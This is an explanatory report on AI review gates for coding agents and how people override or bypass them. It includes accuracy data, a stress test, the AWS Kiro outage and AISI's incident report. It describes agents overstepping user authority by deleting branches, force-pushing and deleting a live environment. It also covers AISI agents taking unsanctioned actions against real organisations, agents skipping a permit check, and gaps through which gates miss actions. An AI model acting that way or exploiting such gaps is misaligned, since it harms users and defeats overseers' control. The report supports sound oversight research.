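# Human overrides of automated review in multi-agent AI systems

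## How automated review gates work and where people can intervene

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by using tools to take actions, such as running commands, editing files or sending requests over a network. Programmers now leave such agents to work for hours at a time, and one bad command can delete shared data or publish a password. OpenAI and Anthropic have responded with an automated check, a *review gate*, that must approve certain actions before they take effect. The model or classifier that makes the gate's decision is the *reviewer agent*, and it works separately from the agent that proposes the action. People can usually overrule these decisions by allowing a blocked action, switching off the gate or stopping the agent.

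The gate is part of the *harness*, the software around the model: its tools, prompts, permissions, memory and review steps. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agent engineering, lists human oversight and approval gates among six dimensions of harness design, alongside sandboxing and permissions. Whoever configures the harness therefore decides which actions are sent to the gate for review.

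### One request, from proposal to decision

*How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an Anthropic engineering post, describes an example from the company's log of agent misbehaviour in which a user asked a coding agent to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work in Git, the software most programmers use to track versions of their code. Some branches exist only on the user's machine, while remote branches sit on a server that colleagues share. The agent listed the remote branches, built a pattern to match the old ones and issued a command to delete them. It had no hostile purpose. Anthropic calls this conduct *overeager*, meaning that the agent understands the goal but goes further toward it than the user would allow.

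A language model can delete something only by producing text that names a tool and its arguments, here a shell command, which the harness then runs. The gate sits between those two steps. The harness holds the command and sends it to the reviewer agent with some record of the conversation. If the reviewer approves, the harness runs the command. If not, the agent gets the refusal and the reason for it, and has to try another approach. Anthropic designed its gate to block this command because the request was vague, the deletion is irreversible and the user may have meant only the local branches.

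People can intervene at several points in this sequence. In an *escalation*, the agent passes the decision to a person with authority to make it, for example by asking the user, "do you mean the remote branches too?" In an *override*, the user looks at the blocked command and tells the harness to run it anyway. In a *bypass*, the action takes effect without the gate examining it, perhaps because the user switched the gate off earlier or pasted the delete command into a terminal, or because the harness exempts that class of action by design. In a *stop*, the user notices branches disappearing and halts the agent or restores what it deleted.

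### Stops and overrides work in opposite directions

Stops and overrides are both forms of human control in which a person corrects a machine, but they affect safety differently. If nobody intervenes, the actions that take effect are exactly those that an agent proposes and the gate approves. A stop removes some of these actions, so any that remain still have the gate's approval. An override adds actions that the gate rejected as unsafe.

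Let m be the share of dangerous actions that the gate misses. If a person watches the approved actions and stops a fraction s of the dangerous ones in time, the share that takes effect falls to m(1 − s). If a person reviews the blocked actions and lets through a fraction h of the dangerous ones, the share rises to m + (1 − m)h. For example, if m is 17% and h is 50%, more than 58% of dangerous actions take effect. No value of h brings the share below m, because overriding a block can restore useful work but cannot stop a dangerous action that the gate missed.

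Stops can also cause problems. Halting agents for no good reason wastes their work, and a halt in the middle of a database migration can leave the data in a worse state than either finishing the migration or never starting it. Undoing an agent's work also takes new commands, which can go wrong. But a halt alone never causes an action that the gate had blocked, so a system can grant the power to stop far more freely than the power to override.

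### Auto-review in OpenAI's Codex

OpenAI released Auto-review in April 2026 for Codex, its coding agent. Until then, Codex users could either approve risky actions one by one or give the agent full access with no local barrier. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) explain why OpenAI gave the decision to a separate agent. Training the main agent to complete the user's task creates pressure for it to treat an approval boundary as another obstacle. The reviewer has the narrower job of ruling on one proposed action, which OpenAI can test and improve separately.

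The design starts with a *sandbox*, a restricted space that limits what the agent can access or change. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the operating system enforces the sandbox, which typically confines the agent to the current workspace, and network access is off by default. In OpenAI's own use of Codex, everyday low-risk actions inside the sandbox proceed without review, while higher-risk actions stop for it.

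The reviewer plays no part while the agent stays inside the sandbox. The agent must ask for approval to go further, for example to delete a remote branch, because the command has to reach a server. OpenAI lets the user choose whether to answer such requests personally, which is the default, or have the reviewer agent answer them. *Auto-review*, the feature's documentation page, calls this "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant". The sandbox keeps its limits, and the same kinds of request need approval: commands that need extra permissions, blocked network connections, edits outside the permitted folders, certain calls to connected apps, and visits to a new website.

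The reviewer is itself a Codex agent, which at release ran on OpenAI's model GPT-5.4 Thinking at a low reasoning setting. It receives the exact request and a compact transcript. The transcript typically includes the user's messages, the main agent's updates to the user, and the relevant tool calls with their outputs, but it leaves out the main agent's hidden reasoning. The reviewer can also run read-only checks to fill gaps in its information, though it rarely does. It weighs what the user wanted, the environment, the security policy and the likely impact, and may approve a nominally risky action if the user explicitly asked for it.

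If the reviewer approves a command, it runs. If the reviewer denies it, the main agent receives the reasons and an instruction not to pursue the same outcome by a workaround. The agent may then continue by a materially safer route or stop and ask the user. The user can also enter a command to approve one retry of the denied action.

Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the process with a snapshot of 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. The agent took 9,280 of them inside the sandbox. The reviewer examined the other 720, approved 713 and denied 7. After four of the denials the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user. Manual approval would have interrupted somebody 720 times. The ratios depend on the task and the sandbox settings, as Trębacz and colleagues note, so the numbers are best read as an illustration of the mechanism. It is still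 important that the sandbox was the only barrier for about 93% of the actions, which the reviewer never received.

OpenAI does not present Auto-review as a guarantee. During red-teaming, in which people and programs deliberately attack a system to find its faults, testers found ways to mislead the reviewer into approving commands. OpenAI also does not offer Auto-review as protection against a model that hides its aims, since such a model could write a request that looks harmless or do damage inside the sandbox.

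### Auto mode in Anthropic's Claude Code

Anthropic released its own gate, auto mode, in March 2026 for the coding agent Claude Code. Users can combine auto mode with a sandbox, but the gate does not rest on one. It sorts actions by type into three tiers:

1. Tools that cannot change anything, such as file reads and text searches, run at once. So do actions that the user's own permission rules allow.
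2. Writes and edits to files inside the project folder also run at once. Anthropic's reasoning is that people can review such edits afterwards through version control.
3. Everything else goes to a classifier. This tier takes in shell commands, web requests, calls to external services, changes to files outside the project, and the start of any subagent.

Many users had written rules that allowed any shell command or any Python program. As an exception in the first tier, auto mode suspends these rules, because otherwise the commands that could do the most damage would never reach the classifier.

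The branch deletion is a shell command, so it falls in the third tier. The classifier, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 at release, works in two stages. First, a fast filter outputs a single token (the smallest unit of a model's output) that means block or allow. It is instructed to err on the side of blocking. If the filter allows the action, the action runs. If the filter flags it, the same model processes the same material again, this time instructed to reason carefully before deciding. Most actions clear the filter, so Anthropic pays for reasoning only on the flagged ones.

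The classifier's input is narrower than that of OpenAI's reviewer. Anthropic passes on the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but removes the agent's own prose and all tool outputs. It removes the prose because an agent might otherwise persuade the classifier with a line such as "the user implicitly approved this earlier". It removes tool outputs since they can carry *prompt injection*, text that an attacker has planted in a file or web page to hijack a model. When Anthropic included both, the classifier did worse on overeager actions. With tool calls alone, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but also blocked things that users had plainly requested. The chosen input still leaves out some relevant information. If the agent cancels "job abc123" and the user never named that job, the input doesn't show whether the agent found the number in a query or made it up.

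The agent has to read tool outputs, so a separate probe scans them first and attaches a warning to anything that looks like a prompt injection. An attacker has to evade the probe, steer the agent into a harmful command, and get that command past a classifier that never receives the attacker's text.

Work that passes between agents needs extra checks. When an agent hands part of a task to another agent, called a *subagent*, its instruction appears where the user's message normally would. A job that no user requested would therefore look fully authorised to a classifier that reviews only the subagent's session. For this reason, auto mode checks the job at the moment of delegation, when it is still clear that the job came from the first agent, not the user, and can refuse it. The subagent's actions then go through the same three tiers. When the subagent finishes, the classifier reviews its full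 history, because an injection may have taken control of it midway. If the classifier flags a problem then, the harness adds a security warning to the subagent's report but still delivers it.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced in August that new sessions on most individual and team plans would start with the gate on. By late 2026, Anthropic had made Claude Sonnet 5 the default classifier and extended its review to messages between agents and writes to certain protected files, including Git's own records and the agent's configuration. Ordinary edits inside the project still skip the classifier.

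### What the published accuracy figures measure

A gate can fail by letting a dangerous action through (a *miss*) or by blocking a harmless one (a *false alarm*). Its *catch rate* is the share of dangerous actions it blocks, so a catch rate of 90% means a miss rate of 10%. Both companies published figures with their first releases.

| Gate | Test material | Sample size | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
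| Auto-review | Real boundary-crossing requests at OpenAI | not given | 99.1% approved | Trębacz and colleagues |
| Auto-review | Synthetic overeager actions | not given | 90.3% caught | Trębacz and colleagues |
| Auto-review | Synthetic prompt injections | not given | 99.3% caught | Trębacz and colleagues |
| Auto mode | Real tool calls by Anthropic staff | 10,000 | 0.4% false alarms | Anthropic |
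| Auto mode | Real overeager actions | 52 | 17% missed | Anthropic |
| Auto mode | Synthetic attempts to leak data | 1,000 | 5.7% missed | Anthropic |

OpenAI's 99.1% comes from comparing the reviewer's decisions with requests that users had approved, so it measures how often the reviewer would have blocked something the user had allowed. If some of those users approved requests without reading them, a reviewer that repeated their mistakes would have scored higher. The catch rates come from synthetic cases, because OpenAI's own traffic contains too few dangerous actions to test on, and they depend on which cases are included. The catch rate for prompt injection is 99.3% on remote code execution, theft of secrets and uploads to outside servers, but it falls to 90.2% when destructive deletions and data tampering are added. Trębacz and colleagues say the extra misses were mostly cases too minor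 to block.

Anthropic's two review stages trade false alarms against missed actions. The fast filter alone raised false alarms on 8.5% of real tool calls, or roughly 850 in 10,000. Adding the reasoning stage cut that to about 40 in 10,000, but misses on real overeager actions rose from 6.6% to 17%. Anthropic calls the 17% "the honest number", and it is the most informative figure in the table because the actions came from real sessions. It is also the least precise, since it represents about nine misses in 52 actions, with a standard 95% interval of roughly 9% to 30%. The sample includes only actions that an employee denied or that somebody flagged later, so it leaves out harm that nobody noticed.

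In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented to the action. For example, it treated a user's request to "clean up the PR" (a pull request, a proposed set of code changes) as permission to force-push, which overwrites the shared history of the code. In other cases, it treated a user's approval of an earlier, similar action as covering a new one. Anthropic tried to correct this by changing the classifier's instructions but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

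Later tests used different cases and gave better results. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked auto mode with synthetic cases. Anthropic strengthened the classifier in response, and its miss rate across those attacks fell from 12% to 7%. In a study with 1,053 paid testers, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to run 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each. No attack succeeded against Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under Auto-review.

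That last comparison is limited evidence about the two gates because the models differed so much without them. Only 0.09% of the attacks succeeded against the newest Claude models with no gate, so the gate had almost nothing left to stop. Against GPT-5.6 Sol in full-access mode, 19.03% succeeded, and Auto-review and its sandbox together prevented more than two thirds of those successes. Anthropic adds that OpenAI has since released a new version of Auto-review, which could change the result.

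### An independent stress test

In April 2026, *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) reported a much worse figure for auto mode, whose gate missed 81.0% of the actions that went beyond the user's authority (95% interval 73.8% to 87.4%). The researchers, who describe their study as the first independent evaluation of the system, wrote 128 prompts in which the user's aim is clear but the permitted targets, the extent of the possible damage or the level of risk is not. They ran Claude Code on these prompts in auto mode and judged each of the 253 actions that changed something.

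Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, a press report on the study, describes the design. The four tasks were branch cleanup, job cancellation, service restart and the cleanup of build artifacts. The prompts for each task varied how precisely the user spoke (four levels), how many objects the action might touch (four levels) and whether the setting was low-risk or high-risk. Claude Opus judged the actions, and people verified its judgements. The scenarios placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side, so they directly tested the weakness Anthropic had already found in its own misses, which was judging what the user had consented to.

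Ji and colleagues attribute the gap between 81% and 17% to the difference in workload and do not claim that Anthropic's figure was wrong. Anthropic had collected real incidents in which an agent overstepped, while the stress test concentrated on borderline cases. More than half of the actions in the stress test were unauthorised, far more than anyone would expect in ordinary use, so its 81% does not estimate how often auto mode normally fails.

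The 115 misses came from two separate faults. In 36.8% of the actions, the agent edited a file inside the project, and the classifier never received those edits. This happened most in artifact cleanup, where agents that lacked the expected command-line tool changed the state files by hand and the miss rate reached 92.9%. The counts in Machine Heart's report imply that 51 of the misses were file edits that skipped the classifier and 64 were actions that it examined and passed. Closing the file-edit exemption would therefore have left more than half of the misses in place. The exemption has lasted, and *Shall We Approve?*, an October 2026 comparison of approval systems, kept it in its test of auto mode.

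Of the 160 actions that reached the classifier, it blocked 29.7% of the unauthorised ones and 31.9% of the authorised ones. On these borderline cases, a block therefore carried almost no information about whether the user had permitted the action. The classifier seems to have reacted to signs of danger in general. The false alarm rate across the whole test rose from 9.2% in low-risk settings to 34.8% in high-risk ones, and the miss rate was highest, at 94.4%, for actions that affected a single object and looked minor.

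### Errors in both directions

Anthropic's launch announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, warned that the gate may allow some risky actions and block some benign ones. When the gate allows a risky action, someone has to stop the agent, but when it blocks a benign one, the work can continue only if the agent finds another route or someone overrides the gate. At OpenAI, Codex reached an acceptable solution by itself after more than half of all denials. An override is needed when the blocked action was the right one and no substitute exists. For example, the old remote branches an agent was blocked from deleting may be the user's own, merged months ago and no longer useful to anyone. An override lets the user act on this information, which the gate lacks.

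If one proposed action in 1,000 is dangerous, the rates from auto mode's first release suggest that a user who overrides a block will usually be right. This is a rough calculation, because the true share of dangerous actions is unknown and the miss and false-alarm rates come from different test sets. Out of 100,000 actions, 100 would be dangerous, and the gate would block 83 of them along with about 400 of the 99,900 harmless ones. Roughly five in six blocks would therefore be false alarms, and users would learn from experience to see blocks as a nuisance. But a blocked action would still be about 170 times as likely to be dangerous as an action picked at random, and a user who overrode all 483 blocks would let through 83 dangerous actions.

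## The routes by which people get around a gate

A person who overrides a gate knows that it refused an action, whereas a bypass produces no refusal to consider. Often the bypass results from a setting someone chose weeks earlier or a default nobody changed. The routes differ in how many actions skip the gate and in who could still notice the bypass.

### Standing allow-rules

An allow-rule is a line in a settings file that lets the harness run any command matching a pattern without requesting approval. People usually add one because a harmless command keeps interrupting their work. A rule for one exact command, such as a project's test run, exempts little, but a rule for every command that begins with "python" exempts almost everything, because a one-line Python program can delete files, read passwords or start any other program on the machine. Commands that match the rule never reach the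 gate, and colleagues are unlikely to notice because the rule is normally in the user's own settings.

As of June 2026, Anthropic found that 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created an allow-rule for shell commands. About 5% allowed any shell command, and another 43% had rules for Python or a similar interpreter, which Anthropic considers equivalent in practice. If these are shares of all active users, as the wording suggests, nearly everyone with a shell rule had one that set no real limit. Expertise does not seem to prevent this. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of users inside OpenAI allowed every command beginning with "python", and in Codex such a rule also lets the command run outside the sandbox. One settings file always allowed a command that starts a second copy of Codex with no restrictions.

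The share of Claude Code users with a shell rule was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Exemptions were accumulating, which can happen even if users are no more impatient than before, because the share still includes people who wrote a rule a year ago and forgot it.

Claude Code checks permission rules before it runs the classifier, and if a rule matches, the classifier doesn't review the action. Auto mode therefore suspends broad rules but keeps narrow ones. Anthropic lists the broad rules as those for any shell command, for interpreters, for scripts run through package managers and for starting other agents.

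Anthropic concedes that any such list will be incomplete, and its release history contains an example. Claude Code's Monitor tool runs commands through the shell. Until version 2.1.236, an allow-rule for Monitor stayed in force in auto mode, so its commands skipped the classifier. Even a narrow rule can allow more than it appears to. The rule for `npm test`, a common way to run a project's tests, permits whatever script the project's configuration names, and an agent can usually edit project files without review.

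### A mode that skips every check

Claude Code's bypass mode skips the permission prompts and the classifier, even for changes to the agent's own configuration. It still blocks commands the user has expressly forbidden, and it shows a prompt before certain drastic deletions, such as wiping the home folder, unless the user has turned that prompt off too. Codex's Full Access mode relies mainly on the model's training to follow policy.

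According to Anthropic, 25% of interactive sessions started in bypass mode, and 62% of users had either used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" on a shell command. The 25% is the better guide to how much work runs without a gate, though some of those sessions presumably ran in containers or virtual machines, where a mistake can do little damage. Anthropic recommends bypass mode only in such isolated environments. The 62% includes anyone who took either step once, and "don't ask again" may have exempted a single harmless command. Anthropic published these figures while arguing for auto mode as the default, so it had a reason to present bypassing as common, but they are direct counts from its own product.

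Administrators can block this route entirely by disabling bypass mode in centrally managed settings, which users cannot change. Claude Code also ignores a project's shared settings file if the file would start a session in bypass mode, so a downloaded project cannot turn off its user's gate that way. Users can still enter bypass mode with little thought, because in a session started with bypass enabled, the option that approves the agent's plan also switches the session to that mode. A user who approves the plan therefore also approves every later action, including those outside the plan.

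### Running the blocked command oneself

Some blocks are *hard denials*, which no user can override inside the system. For example, Anthropic designed auto mode's classifier never to approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination, even if the user asks for it. But Anthropic tells users who need such an action to leave auto mode or run the command themselves in a terminal.

A command that the user pastes into a terminal runs with all of that user's permissions, and the gate receives no information about it. The people best placed to notice it are those who can see its effects, such as a company's network security team or the operator of the server that receives the data. Users take this route because it is fast, and they may well be right that the block was a false alarm. It also has one advantage over a standing exemption, which is that it covers only a single command that a person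 chose to run.

Leaving auto mode has a wider effect because it immediately restores the broad allow-rules that auto mode suspends. If a user leaves auto mode to send one file and forgets to switch back, any old rule that allows Python will let the agent run any Python program without a classifier check or a permission prompt.

### Merging code without review

A colleague usually reads a pull request before anyone merges it into the shared code. Hosting services such as GitHub can enforce this with *branch protection*, a server rule that blocks a merge until somebody has approved it. This is also a gate, with the advantage of being outside the agent's harness. But repository administrators can often suspend or bypass the rule. When an administrator does so for an agent's work, the change can enter the shared code without a second reader or a completed test run. A colleague could later find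 the unapproved merge in the project's history, but by then the code may be running. Administrators may bypass review because they work alone and have no reviewer, or because a fix is urgent and the reviewer is asleep.

By default, auto mode stops the agent from approving its own pull request, disabling the automated tests, or merging a pull request that no human has approved. At launch in March 2026, Anthropic also blocked direct pushes to a project's main branch. By late 2026, Anthropic allowed them by default, subject to a check on their content, and relied on the server's branch protection to stop the rest. This is reasonable where branch protection exists. If it doesn't, or if the agent uses the credentials of an administrator who is exempt from it, nothing requires a human to read the code before it reaches the main branch.

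A required approval can also be a formality. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* cites a survey of 1,100 developers in which 96% did not trust AI-written code to work correctly, yet only 48% always checked it before committing it. The survey came from SonarSource, which sells a code-scanning tool and so benefits from concern about AI-written code.

### Inherited permissions and the AWS disruption

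An agent often works with its user's credentials, so the servers it contacts treat it as that person. If an organisation lets an engineer change live systems without approval, it also lets any agent the engineer starts do the same, perhaps without anyone having considered this. The servers' logs may show only the engineer's name.

This route is central to a 13-hour disruption at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, in December 2025. According to GeekWire's summary of a Financial Times report, four people familiar with the matter said that engineers had allowed Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, to change a system and that Kiro had decided to "delete and recreate the environment". A senior AWS employee told the Financial Times that engineers had let the agent resolve a problem without human intervention, and that the outages were "small but entirely foreseeable".

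Amazon denies that AI caused the disruption. It blames user error, specifically a misconfigured role (a set of permissions that a user can take on), and says the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual command. Amazon says the interruption was brief, affected one service in one of 39 regions, and led to no customer inquiries. The service was AWS Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their spending. A spokesperson told The Stack that Kiro asks for authorisation before any action by default, and that the engineer's role had "broader permissions than expected". Amazon also called the newspaper's claim of a second AWS incident entirely false, and later told GeekWire that that event took place elsewhere in the company.

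The two accounts conflict less than their tone suggests. TechTarget notes that Amazon neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro deleted the environment, and no one disputes that the engineer's permissions were too broad. Amazon is right that a person with the same role could have done the same damage by hand. But a person has an obvious chance to reconsider before deleting a live system, whereas an agent may treat the deletion as one more step in a repair.

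Neither account establishes whether an engineer approved an authorisation request from Kiro or had configured it not to request authorisation. If Kiro did request it, the prompt worked and the engineer made a poor decision. In either case, requiring a second person's approval could have stopped the change. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to production, the systems that customers use, but The Stack noted that Amazon did not say who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers access by agents.

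The dispute about AI's role continued into 2026, with further incidents and a reported rule on senior sign-off for AI-assisted changes. Fortune (2026) reported that internal Amazon documents had originally named these changes as a factor in a "trend of incidents". Amazon replied that only one recent incident had involved AI tools, and that the cause of that incident was unrelated to AI.

AWS's advice to its own customers would close much of this route. AWS's *Agent identity and permission management* recommends separate permissions for agents and humans, with each agent getting only what it needs. KBY Technologies' *AWS IAM for Agents, Bedrock Gateway and Greenlight* reports that AWS previewed individual identities for agents in December 2026. With these, a server could refuse a request from an agent even if it would allow the same request from the agent's user.

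### Gates that someone has to switch on

A gate that is off by default protects only the people who turn it on. Auto mode began this way in March 2026, when Anthropic required command-line users to enable it with a special option and left it off by default in the desktop app. In August, it became the default on most non-enterprise plans but stayed optional for enterprise customers. Later versions of Claude Code started interactive sessions in auto mode on every plan. Users without it were not necessarily unprotected, since the standard alternative was to approve actions by hand. An administrator could find out which users lacked auto mode by comparing settings across the organisation, but an individual session would not look wrong.

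In *Opt-In Isn't a Guardrail*, Meiklejohn (2026) describes a stricter gate he built for agents working on his live-music app. Each pull request needed a permit, a file that declared the change's scope and risk and pointed to evidence that the tests had passed. A server check enforced this rule. Meiklejohn then added a script to catch missing permits before the code left the agent's machine, but somebody had to install it separately in every copy of the project. Over a few weeks, agents skipped, broke or bypassed the permit nine times. In his view, an agent working toward a pull request will not stop to install something that doesn't help with its task.

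Then a change with a complete permit crashed nearly every page of the app during a live concert. The tests had checked the loading screen, which worked, but not the page that appeared after it. Undoing the change through a pull request would have required about ten minutes of checks, so Meiklejohn bypassed his own gate and rolled back three releases directly at his hosting provider.

This is one developer's account of one small project, but it shows two design faults. The script was too easy to skip, and the server check also applied to emergency rollbacks. A rollback restores an earlier version and adds no new code, so it had little need to wait for the checks that a new change must pass.

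### An authorised exemption at the UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, removed safeguards for official reasons when it ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models in July 2026. Staff gave the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, which block dangerous hacking behaviour. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, staff wanted to measure the most the models could do, and such settings were common in evaluations of this kind.

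In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations. AISI found no evidence of resulting harm. The agents used internet access that staff had granted for downloading tools, and did not break out of their sandbox. Both exemptions applied together, so the runs cannot show how much the missing classifiers contributed. Some runs also had a faulty prompt that made the task appear impossible within its rules, but agents took unsanctioned actions in some correctly configured runs too.

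Nobody was using purpose-built monitoring to watch the evaluation. The behaviour began on 25 July. AISI's general security monitoring flagged unusual data transfers on 28 July, and staff shut down every run within an hour. AISI acknowledges that several attempts failed only because people were vigilant, and that no technical barrier stopped them.

AISI had weighed and accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models, but it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough" as the models became more capable. The exemption was officially approved but had no end date. AISI now requires staff to justify internet access each time and is adding monitoring that can block actions during a run. It also advises evaluators to limit in advance how far an agent could reach if it ignored its instructions.

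### Friction and convenience as causes

Trębacz and colleagues blame friction for much of the bypassing they found. Codex's default mode stopped users over ordinary network requests and simple scripts, and frustrated users switched to Full Access or wrote overly broad rules. Anthropic's customers describe the same pressure. Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, reports that engineers at Nuro, a self-driving company, hated approving prompts, but the company considered it too dangerous to let them skip permissions. One engineer, Kai Zhou, built his own gate, in which a small model approved the roughly 90% of actions that were routine and sent sensitive ones to a person. At the software company Gusto, according to Anthropic, engineers tired of permission prompts were moving toward bypassing the checks entirely.

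If friction is the main cause, a gate that interrupts less should reduce bypassing. Usage inside OpenAI offers some support for this. By the end of April 2026, Auto-review accounted for most of the company's internal use of the Codex desktop app, measured in tokens, and its share was growing. But OpenAI and Anthropic both sell the remedy they recommend, and Anthropic chose which customers to feature.

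Exemptions are wider than reducing friction requires. A user tired of approving one Python script needs only a rule for that script, but a rule for all of Python is easier to write and never needs updating. It also stays in force after the task is finished. In the AWS disruption and the AISI runs, broad access was already in place, and narrowing it would have taken work. Nothing in the accounts of either suggests that people were trying to escape tiresome prompts. Designers make similar choices. Anthropic let edits inside the project skip the classifier, partly to avoid delay, and that exemption was behind many of the misses in Ji and colleagues' stress test.

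Some users switch out of auto mode to check their agent's actions more closely when they can see what is at stake, so leaving auto mode is not always an attempt to avoid review. Vorwerck describes a Gusto engineer, Chad Kunsman, who leaves it when he works on live infrastructure so that he can check each tool call by hand. Zhou does the same before his agent sends a code review to a colleague.

Friction probably explains most of the demand for exemptions, and convenience explains why people make them so broad and leave them in place. Fewer prompts would help with allow-rules and bypass mode, but would not fix an engineer's excessive permissions or a testing exemption that nobody reconsiders. For those, somebody has to narrow the access or set an end date.

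The 25% of sessions that started in bypass mode date from before Anthropic changed the default. A large fall in that share since then would support the friction argument, although the count would miss commands that users paste into a terminal, which the harness doesn't record.

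## How an override brings back the failure the gate prevented

A gate's catch rate is the share of dangerous actions reaching it that it initially blocks. It doesn't account for dangerous actions that bypass the gate or blocks that people later reverse. The owner of the data at risk needs to know the share of all dangerous actions that remain blocked after people intervene.

### The effective catch rate

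Let c be the gate's catch rate, b the share of dangerous actions that bypass it, and o the chance that a person overrides a correct block. A dangerous action stays blocked only if it reaches the gate, the gate catches it and nobody overrides the block. The effective catch rate is therefore

E = (1 − b) × c × (1 − o).

When people often override a gate's correct blocks, improving its classifier further gains little. Suppose a quarter of dangerous actions bypass the gate, the gate catches 89% of the rest, and people override half of its correct blocks. Then E, the share of dangerous actions that stay blocked, is 0.75 × 0.89 × 0.5, or about 33%. A perfect classifier would raise E only to 37.5%, while halving the override rate would raise it to about 50%.

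The formula assumes that bypassed actions meet no other check. A sandbox, a server's branch protection or a user who stops the agent in time would make the true figure higher. The formula also counts dangerous actions, whereas the published usage figures count users or sessions. The 25% of Claude Code sessions that started in bypass mode equals b only if dangerous actions are as common in those sessions as elsewhere. The formula also assumes that a blocked agent won't try another way. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, points out that agents are designed to look for another path after a refusal, and that this path may lead to the same harm. The formula also treats every override as effective, but in Codex, a retry that the user has approved still goes through the reviewer, which can deny it again if policy puts that class of action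 beyond the user's authority.

The least certain term is o. Trębacz and colleagues list user overrides among the things OpenAI monitors in production but give no rate. Estimates have to come from experiments in which people approve or refuse an agent's requests.

### Anthropic's study of 1,053 testers

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for what they understood to be a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study, where permission prompts appeared as they would in normal use. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving it did no damage. Anthropic compared the testers' decisions with auto mode's on the same commands.

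The testers blocked 143 of the commands (13.6%) and the classifier blocked 937 (89.0%). Both blocked 137, the classifier alone blocked 800, and the testers alone blocked 6.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester allowed | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If these testers had the last word on every block, only the 137 commands that both they and the classifier rejected would stay blocked, or 13.0%. The testers would release 800 of the 937 commands the classifier blocked, so in the formula b is zero, c is 89.0% and o is 85.4%. This is slightly worse than having no gate and letting the testers review everything, because no tester would review the 6 commands that the testers caught and the classifier missed. If either the tester or the classifier could block a command, 943 would stay blocked, or 89.6%,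 which is 6 more than with the classifier alone.

The testers also rarely blocked the dangerous commands that the classifier missed. They blocked 5.2% of those (6 of 116), compared with 14.6% of the commands that the classifier blocked, so the two tended to miss the same commands. The 5.2% figure is imprecise because the counts are small, but there is no evidence here that people notice the dangers a classifier overlooks.

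The 13.0% is a calculation that assumes users treat a gate's blocks exactly as the testers treated prompts. No tester saw a denial or the reasons for one. A message that a command would delete two colleagues' branches might make someone think more carefully than a routine prompt does. Overriding also takes some effort. In Codex, the user has to open a list of recent denials and pick one. On the other hand, a user facing a block has work to finish and an agent that has stopped, while the testers had little reason to care whether a command ran.

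### How far the study applies to real work

Anthropic ran the study on its own product and published it in the announcement that made auto mode the default. The sample is large enough that chance matters little, since a standard 95% interval for the testers' catch rate runs from about 12% to 16%. But the testers were not working in their own code, so they had nothing to lose if a folder was deleted, and people may be more careful with their own projects. Their expertise is also unclear, because Anthropic calls them professional testers in its text but developers in its chart, as quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog. Willison accepted that constant approval requests do not produce safe behaviour, but pointed out that auto mode still missed 11% of the commands.

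The study also tested only one type of request, the permission prompt for a single command. Claude Code users reject 3% of these prompts, but they reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents before starting a task. Apparently, people do push back when they have a readable proposal. This doesn't mean that they would catch a dangerous plan, because they may reject a plan just to get a different design. The 97% approval rate for prompts doesn't prove carelessness either. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer who blocked only the dangerous ones would approve 99.9%.

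Anthropic examined Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged for review, all from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 on the severity of the harm and on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 7 meant damage such as deleting rows from a production database. Harmful actions at or above that level that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of manually approved sessions, compared with 2.4% of auto mode sessions. Auto mode did better at every severity level Anthropic tested.

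Auto mode looks safer in this comparison, as it did in the tester study, but the comparison can't show that the mode caused the difference. Users chose their own mode, and some switch to manual approval when they work on live systems, where a mistake does more damage. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions. If the pipeline flags attempted harm as well as completed harm, auto mode sessions in which the classifier blocked the attempt would enter the sample and lower auto mode's percentage. The production rates differ by a factor of 2.6, a smaller gap than in the experiment, where testers allowed nearly eight times as many dangerous commands as the classifier. Real users may be more careful than the testers were, or the smaller gap may come from how the sessions were selected.

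Both comparisons concern a typical person, rather than a careful one, reviewing in place of a gate. When Anthropic released auto mode, it acknowledged that someone who carefully approves every action by hand would arguably be less safe after switching to it. It still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to production systems.

### Other estimates of the chance of an override

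The closest direct measurement of o comes from *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), a preregistered independent study. In it, 113 participants without professional software backgrounds supervised a scripted assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and errands. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. For 44 participants, a model reviewed each action first. It allowed 8 and referred the other 10 to the participant, including all 7 that overreached.

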